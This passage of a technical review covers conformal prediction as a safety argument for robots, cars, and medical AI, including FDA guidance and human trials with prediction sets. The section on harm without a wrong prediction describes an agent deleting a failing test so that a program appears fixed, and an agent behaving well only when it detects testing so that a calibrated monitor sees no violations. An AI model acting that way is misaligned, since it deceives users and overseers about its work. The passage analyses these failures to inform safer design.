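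The threshold now depends on the hardest moment in each run, so the sets can be larger than necessary at easy moments. The guarantee also doesn't extend to runs longer than those used for calibration, and the risk of failure still accumulates across runs. At ε = 0.05 per run, 100 independent runs have a 99.4% chance of containing at least one failure, so an operator has to decide how many failed runs a year are acceptable and set ε accordingly.

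### When actions change the data

Calibration on whole runs seems flawed because a robot's actions affect its later observations. If the thresholds change the actions, runs in deployment should differ from the calibration runs.

KnowNo avoids this problem. In its calibration runs, every earlier step was correct. In use, as long as each set contains the right action, the robot either takes that action or asks a person, who picks it, so the run develops as a calibration run would. It can differ only after a set leaves out the right action, and by then the run already counts as a failure. The braking robot avoids the problem in a similar way, because it behaves exactly as it would without a monitor until the first alarm and then stops permanently.

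Neither argument works if the system keeps acting in a new way and people react to it. Suppose engineers calibrate on pedestrians near a cautious car and obtain a threshold of q = 0.8 metres. The smaller safety zone lets the car drive faster and closer to pedestrians. They may then hesitate or jump back, which makes them harder to predict, so the old threshold is too low. A new threshold changes how the car drives, which changes the pedestrians' behaviour again.

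*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) handles this by enlarging the safety zone before each change of policy:

r_new = q_old + M.

M is an upper bound on how much the change can raise the threshold needed. If M is 0.3 metres, the new policy has to keep pedestrians outside a zone of 1.1 metres until the engineers have collected data on how people respond to it. The guarantee depends on M being a true upper bound, and people's reactions to an untried driving style are hard to bound. A very cautious M could also leave the car no room to move. Small policy changes should help with both problems.

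*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also starts from a policy known to be safe and builds on the weighted methods for covariate shift. According to its review of those methods, the weights are hard to evaluate for high-dimensional data, which has limited the methods' practical use.

When the system's own choices cause the shift, part of the weight is easy to calculate, because the engineers know how often each policy takes each action. If the old policy turned left 20% of the time in a given situation and the new policy does so 60% of the time, a left turn there has a weight of 3. But the weights multiply over a run. Ten such turns give a weight of 3^10, or about 59,000, so a single calibration run could largely determine the threshold.

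Outside causes add to these shifts. *When Environments Shift* lists traffic density, visibility on the road and social norms as things that can differ between calibration and use. A car calibrated in one city may therefore need new data in another, even if its policy stays the same.

### Misses in the costliest cases

The argument covers how many actions are unsafe but not how much harm each one does. At ε = 0.01, a car may mispredict 10 of 1,000 pedestrians. If 5 of the 1,000 are children who run into the road, all 5 could be among the 10 mispredicted.

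Misses can be concentrated in dangerous situations because these are often rare, so the network has few training examples of them and predicts them badly. In the hospital alarm test, all 13 misses were real emergencies.

A separate threshold for the dangerous cases, or a loss that counts them more heavily, can correct this, but both need examples of those cases. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1% for children running into the road, with δ = 0.05, the engineers need at least 299 recorded cases. If these make up 5 in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, collecting them takes about 60,000 encounters. Staged or simulated cases are easier to get, but a guarantee based on them applies only to staged or simulated cases.

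As with the silenced alarms, the guarantee doesn't limit the error rate among the cases in which the system acts alone. KnowNo's kitchen robot acted without asking in about a third of tasks, and the guarantee allowed errors in 15% of all tasks. If all of these errors fell within that third, about 45% of the robot's unassisted actions would be wrong. Engineers would have to limit the error rate among unassisted actions directly, as selective generation does for answers.

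### Opponents

An opponent who can find a case that the prediction set gets wrong can repeat it, as with altered images. If the system stops or asks for help when its sets are large, an opponent can also disrupt it by enlarging the sets, without causing a miss. Someone who stands at the kerb and sways towards the road can keep a cautious car waiting, and a few ambiguous objects on a counter can make a robot ask about every step. Coverage remains perfect in both cases because the sets still contain the truth.

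Park and colleagues state that their guarantees exclude adversarial examples and any change in how often different inputs occur. The enlarged safety zone in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* tolerates hostile changes only up to size M. Whether an opponent stays within that limit depends on what they can physically do, so a limit based on walking speed is easier to justify than one based on the opponent's intentions.

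### Harm without a wrong prediction

A system can also do harm when all its predictions are correct. Suppose a user asks a software agent to fix a program that fails one of its tests. The agent predicts that deleting the test will remove the failure. It deletes the test, and the prediction set contains the actual result. The harm comes from the second premise, because the engineers defined a safe action as one that leaves no failing tests, while the user wanted a working program.

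The argument also assumes that the system can act only through the prediction set. This holds in KnowNo because the language model writes down options and a separate program carries out the selected one. An agent that can run any command on a computer can act outside its instructions whatever the set contains. Restricting which files, accounts and networks the agent can reach addresses this problem more directly than lowering ε.

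The theorem could cover some of this harm if engineers had a judge mark whether the agent stayed within its instructions in each recorded run, and used those marks to calibrate a monitor that stops suspicious runs. But if an agent behaves well only when it detects a test, the calibration set contains no violations, and more runs of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

### What the FDA asks about uncertainty

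The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before they go on sale. Its draft guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), says that information on "the uncertainty of device outputs" is important because it helps reviewers interpret those outputs. It also says that all performance estimates on the label "should be provided with confidence intervals". In FDA guidance, "should" means a recommendation, not a requirement, and this document is a draft marked "Not for Implementation". An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list of planned guidance.

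A prediction set lists the possible diagnoses for one patient, while a confidence interval for performance describes a device's average over patients. If a device's sets contain the correct diagnosis for 270 of 300 test patients, the measured coverage is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 93%. A manufacturer whose device outputs prediction sets would have to report both the sets and the interval.

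The draft suggests repeatability and reproducibility studies as one way to quantify the uncertainty of outputs. These studies show whether the device gives the same output when someone repeats the measurement. They cannot replace a coverage test, because a network can be perfectly repeatable and still misclassify the same melanoma as a mole every time.

Other recommendations in the draft relate more directly to the premises of the safety argument. The FDA asks for results by patient group, clinical site and type of equipment, and warns that good performance in some groups can hide poor performance in others. Results by site would reveal low coverage at a hospital if it supplied enough test cases. The draft also lists federated learning among the training methods that manufacturers should describe.

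The FDA describes post-approval monitoring plans to detect shifts in the input data, in how common a disease is and in how users behave. When a doctor makes the final decision, the FDA also wants evidence on how the doctor and the device perform together, usually from studies that compare doctors with and without the device.

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It outlines a possible risk framework with two axes and a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on how physicians train and qualify, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. It also raises questions about AI agents. The agency is taking comments until October 19, 2026. Its page on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper "does not represent draft or final guidance", so manufacturers cannot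 yet treat anything in it as an evidence requirement.

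## Trials with people and studies in clinics

A prediction set can contain the right answer and still not help, because someone has to pick one answer from it. In randomised trials published in 2024, members of the public labelled pictures, texts and recordings. Those who saw prediction sets were more accurate than those who had no help, mostly when the sets were small. A search in October 2026 found no such trial with clinicians. The studies it found on patient data evaluated the sets but not people's decisions.

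### Sets against lists of fixed length

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, recruited 450 people online and gave each of them one of three tasks. The tasks were to name the object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in a Reddit comment, or the type of thing a name in a sentence refers to, such as an athlete or a company. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers for every item, and 50 saw a RAPS set. The researchers chose ε so that the sets had about the same coverage as the lists of three, and displayed the coverage figure next to the answers.

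The last two columns give the gain in accuracy from the sets, measured in standard deviations of the participants' accuracy. All six gains were statistically significant.

| Task (2024 experiment) | Coverage | Average set | Gain over no help | Gain over lists of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, 20 choices | 94% | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions, 10 choices | 92% | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names, 20 choices | 98% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

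In the emotion task, the gain of 0.4 means that people were right 59.1% of the time with sets and 55.4% with lists of three. Sets clearly saved time only in the names task, and in the emotion task people without help were the fastest on average.

The sets helped most when they contained a single answer. In a follow-up, 50 more people did the emotion task with less well-tuned sets, which averaged 2.8 answers instead of 2.5. Their accuracy was 56.9%, which is 2.2 points lower than the first group's, a difference small enough to be chance. They did about as well as the first group at any given set size, but they saw fewer sets with one answer.

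The trial had no group that saw only the model's top answer, which matters for interpreting the gains. In the emotion task that answer was right 67% of the time, so the model alone would have been more accurate than the participants who used its prediction sets, as it would have been in the names task. Participants could not just follow the model, because the researchers didn't show which answer in the set the model ranked as most likely.

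### Sets against a single answer

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 599 people to label 16 ImageNet photographs each, 12 of which were heavily blurred or covered with artificial snow or frost. Participants could choose any of the 1,000 labels and earned $0.25 for each correct one. To compare types of help, the researchers randomly assigned participants to get no help, the network's top answer with its probability, the top ten answers with their probabilities, or a RAPS set with a 95% coverage target.

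Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with sets. The small differences between the last three figures hide large ones between types of photograph:

| Photographs (2024 experiment) | Average set | Top answer | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, unaltered, smaller sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Easy, altered | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
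| Hard, altered, smaller sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, altered, larger sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On the easy altered photographs, the network's top answer was always right, and the other answers in the set only distracted people. On the hard ones, the top answer was almost always wrong, and people who saw it did worse than people without help. People without help got 23.6% right in the third row and 52.2% in the fourth. Sets of about 30 answers nearly doubled accuracy compared with no help, but sets of about 91 made no difference.

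The sets had no probabilities next to the answers, whereas the other displays did, so the trial can't separate the effect of listing several answers from the effect of the numbers. The altered photographs broke exchangeability, yet the sets still contained the right answer for 90% of the hard photographs. Zhang and colleagues had selected the photographs, and coverage was nearer 80% in other selections. The trial therefore doesn't show what people do when coverage falls sharply.

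Participants misjudged how much the displays had helped them. They offered an average of $1.78 to use the prediction sets again for another 16 photographs, although the sets had raised their earnings by only about $0.98. They offered almost the same amount for each of the other two displays.

### Limiting people to the set

A hospital could even require its doctors to choose from the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared this strict rule with a lenient one that also offered the option "Other". Its 2,751 participants gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 photographs of 16 kinds of object. People were right 76% of the time on their own, and the classifier 85%. The strict rule gave higher accuracy than the lenient one at every competitive value of ε. Presumably people with the "Other" option abandoned sets that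 contained the right answer more often than they corrected sets that didn't.

Under the strict rule, ε can be tuned for accuracy. A low ε gives large sets, which make the choice hard, and a high ε gives sets that often leave out the right answer, so that people can't choose it. To find the best ε with few trials, the researchers use each answer to test many values. They assume that someone who picks the right answer from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that contains it. If a doctor correctly picks melanoma from {mole, melanoma, keratosis}, the algorithm counts a success for each higher ε at which the set still contains melanoma, and a failure for each ε at which it doesn't. Nobody can check the assumption for an individual decision, but on average people were more accurate with smaller sets, except on very easy photographs.

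Prediction sets that raise average accuracy can still cause harm in some cases. Suppose the sets omit the right diagnosis in 10% of cases, and a doctor working alone would have got half of these right. In 5% of all cases, the strict rule then forces a wrong answer where the doctor alone would have been right. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) uses conformal risk control to keep the rate of such cases below a chosen limit. The method estimates this rate from answers that people gave on their own, which requires a similar untestable assumption. Data from two earlier studies showed a trade-off between accuracy and harm.

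It remains unclear how a doctor should use a prediction set when the choice is free. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best use of a set is underdefined. The set {mole, melanoma} is the same whether the probability of melanoma is 4% or 45%. If missing a melanoma is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, a doctor should order a biopsy whenever the probability is above 2%. The doctor can apply that threshold with accurate probabilities but not with the set alone. A very cautious doctor can still follow the simple rule of ordering a biopsy whenever the set includes melanoma. *Conformal Policy Control* cites a 2025 theoretical result that prediction sets are particularly suitable for risk-averse decisions of this kind.

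### When sets help some groups more than others

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested whether prediction sets help people equally with cases from different groups. The 600 participants named a person's occupation from a photograph or a short biography, or the emotion in an actor's voice. The researchers grouped the photographs by the age of the person shown, and the biographies and recordings by the person's gender.

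For each task, 50 participants had no help and 50 saw ordinary sets with one threshold. Another 50 saw sets with a separate threshold for each group, which equalises coverage across groups. The last 50 saw sets from a single probability cutoff, which was tuned to keep error small at a given average set size and had no conformal guarantee.

To measure the benefit for a group, the researchers divided the odds of a right answer with prediction sets by the odds without help. Each cell below gives the largest difference in average set size between groups, followed by the ratio of the largest group benefit to the smallest. A ratio of 1 means all groups benefited equally.

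| Task (2024 experiment) | One threshold | Threshold per group | Probability cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.75, 1.26 | 3.16, 1.51 | 1.10, 1.11 |
| Biographies | 0.03, 1.12 | 0.43, 1.33 | 0.01, 1.34 |
| Voices | 0.07, 1.01 | 0.71, 1.28 | 0.12, 1.02 |

In all three tasks, the benefits were less equal when coverage was equal. Separate thresholds multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.37 for photographs of younger people and by 0.91 for photographs of older people. Someone who is right 60% of the time without help would be right 67% of the time for the younger group and 58% for the older one.

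The proposed explanation is that separate thresholds enlarge the sets for groups that are harder for the network and shrink the sets for easier ones. People benefit most from small sets, so the gap in their accuracy between groups grows. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equal set sizes instead of equal coverage.

The evidence for this is suggestive. Several of the figures for single groups, including the 0.91, are not statistically significant. The ratio can't fall below 1, so chance pushes it up, especially with the four age groups. If separate thresholds made no difference, they would still have the higher ratio in all three tasks about one time in eight. One result also contradicts the explanation. With the probability cutoff, the sets for men's and women's biographies were nearly identical in size, yet the ratio was 1.34, the highest for that task.

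Whether equal coverage or equal set size is fairer depends on who uses the prediction sets. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extremes, an expert who always recognises the right answer if the set contains it and a guesser who picks from the set at random. Suppose two groups both have 90% coverage, but one group's sets always contain two answers and the other's always contain five. The expert is right 90% of the time for both groups, while the guesser is right 45% of the time for the first and 18% for the second. Equal coverage therefore gives the two groups equal accuracy only when the expert uses the sets. The participants in these trials were somewhere between the two extremes, and a dermatologist should be closer to the expert.

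Later papers have pursued both aims. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) follows the recommendation by analysing a method that clusters labels to reduce differences in set size. *FedCF* (2025), a method for federated learning, instead limits differences in coverage between groups, and a stricter limit makes the sets larger on average. According to *Tilted Mondrian* (2026), large sets may sometimes be unavoidable. If a group has many ambiguous cases, smaller sets would lower its coverage. For example, if the network is less accurate for melanomas on dark skin, equal set sizes could leave out the correct diagnosis more often, and under a strict rule the doctor could not add it back. A network that is more accurate for that group would narrow the gaps in both set size and coverage.

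### What benchmark measures predict about people

People in the trials generally did better with smaller sets, which supports the benchmark practice of comparing set sizes at equal coverage. But average size is an incomplete measure. If half of the sets contain one answer and half contain three, the average is two, the same as if every set contained two. The mixture is probably more useful, because people gain most from single answers.

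In the first trial by Cresswell and colleagues, participants without help also did worse on the items for which the model produced large sets. This makes a large set a useful warning, but it complicates the plan of leaving uncertain cases to a doctor. The doctor would receive the cases that people also find hardest, so the doctor's usual accuracy would overestimate their accuracy on these cases.

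Coverage was a much weaker predictor of people's accuracy. In the emotion task, the sets contained the right answer for 92% of comments, but people chose it for only 59%, so for at least 33% of comments they chose a wrong answer even though the set included the right one. On the photographs with 91 answers per set, people did no better with 90% coverage than with no help.

People seem to read such long lists rather than ignore them. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, about half of the participants with prediction sets took every answer for the altered photographs from the sets. On hard unaltered photographs, the set contained the right label for 60% of their mistakes. They apparently failed to recognise it among the other labels. Benchmarks in which a computer checks whether the set contains the right label cannot detect this failure.

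### Studies on patient records

In the closest trial with clinicians, *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) asked 259 clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure in hospital patients, and randomly assigned them to an AI system that showed all its predictions or to one that withheld some. Withholding a prediction is more like a language model answering "I don't know" than like giving a list of possible diagnoses. Other recent work simulates the human reader. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, used recorded labels for everyday images to study which of several experts to rely on for each image.

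Most clinical research on prediction sets uses stored records. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, applied conformal prediction to prostate pathology. Later studies have extended it to other diseases, and most of them use the sets to flag doubtful cases.

In *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty*, a random forest (a collection of decision trees, not a neural network) predicts the type of multiple sclerosis a patient has at a hospital visit. Its observed error was close to the chosen level across a range of levels. The calibration data were 5,771 visits by 720 patients, about eight visits each, so the examples were not independent.

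*Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* treats each person, not each cough, as one example. It suggests retesting anyone whose prediction set contains both "tuberculosis" and "no tuberculosis". Adding clinical information to the recordings made the sets smaller at the same coverage, so fewer people would need a second test.

Prediction sets can have good coverage on stored records and still not make sense to a specialist. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for images of cervical cells with the labels that several experts had given each image. It tested three conformal methods on three networks. The sets reliably contained the true class, but they often also included classes that the experts considered unlikely. This could make doctors trust the sets less, or lead to tests for diseases that no expert suspected.

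Some medical papers also overstate the guarantee. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* writes the coverage formula as if it held for each patient's slide, although its explanation then averages over patients. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may rely on too small a calibration set, because the average guarantee holds for a set of any size. The paper considers PAC guarantees more relevant in practice.

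### Silent running and use in care

Before doctors see a system's predictions, a hospital can test the system silently by running it on new patients and storing the output. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes such a test at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. For six months in 2024, a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions, and staff did not see the predictions. The study did not use prediction sets, and a search found no silent test that did.

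A silent run would be an easy way to test coverage under real conditions. With about 175 admissions a month, the monthly coverage of valid 90% sets would vary by chance by roughly 2 percentage points either way, so a fall to 80% would probably be visible within a month. But a silent run can't show whether the sets improve decisions, because nobody reads them.

The search also found no study of prediction sets in routine care. Evidence on other AI tools suggests that such a study should measure patients' outcomes as well as clinicians' decisions. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (NIHR Birmingham BRC, June 2026) reports that, in a large randomised trial, a generative AI tool improved the quality of clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes.

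Hospitals have used federated learning on real networks, at least for training. *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer* describes a model for heart scans trained across eight German university hospitals, each connected to a server at Heidelberg University. Other studies are further from use. *Multicenter Privacy‐Preserving Federated Models for Predicting Postoperative Delirium and Acute Kidney Injury* simulated federated training on past records from four centres. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, which used data from two centres, calls for further studies of implementation and clinical benefit.

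A search of PubMed, a database of medical research, found no studies of a federated network with prediction sets being used in patient care. A hospital or company could be using one without having published a study, and the search did not cover news reports.
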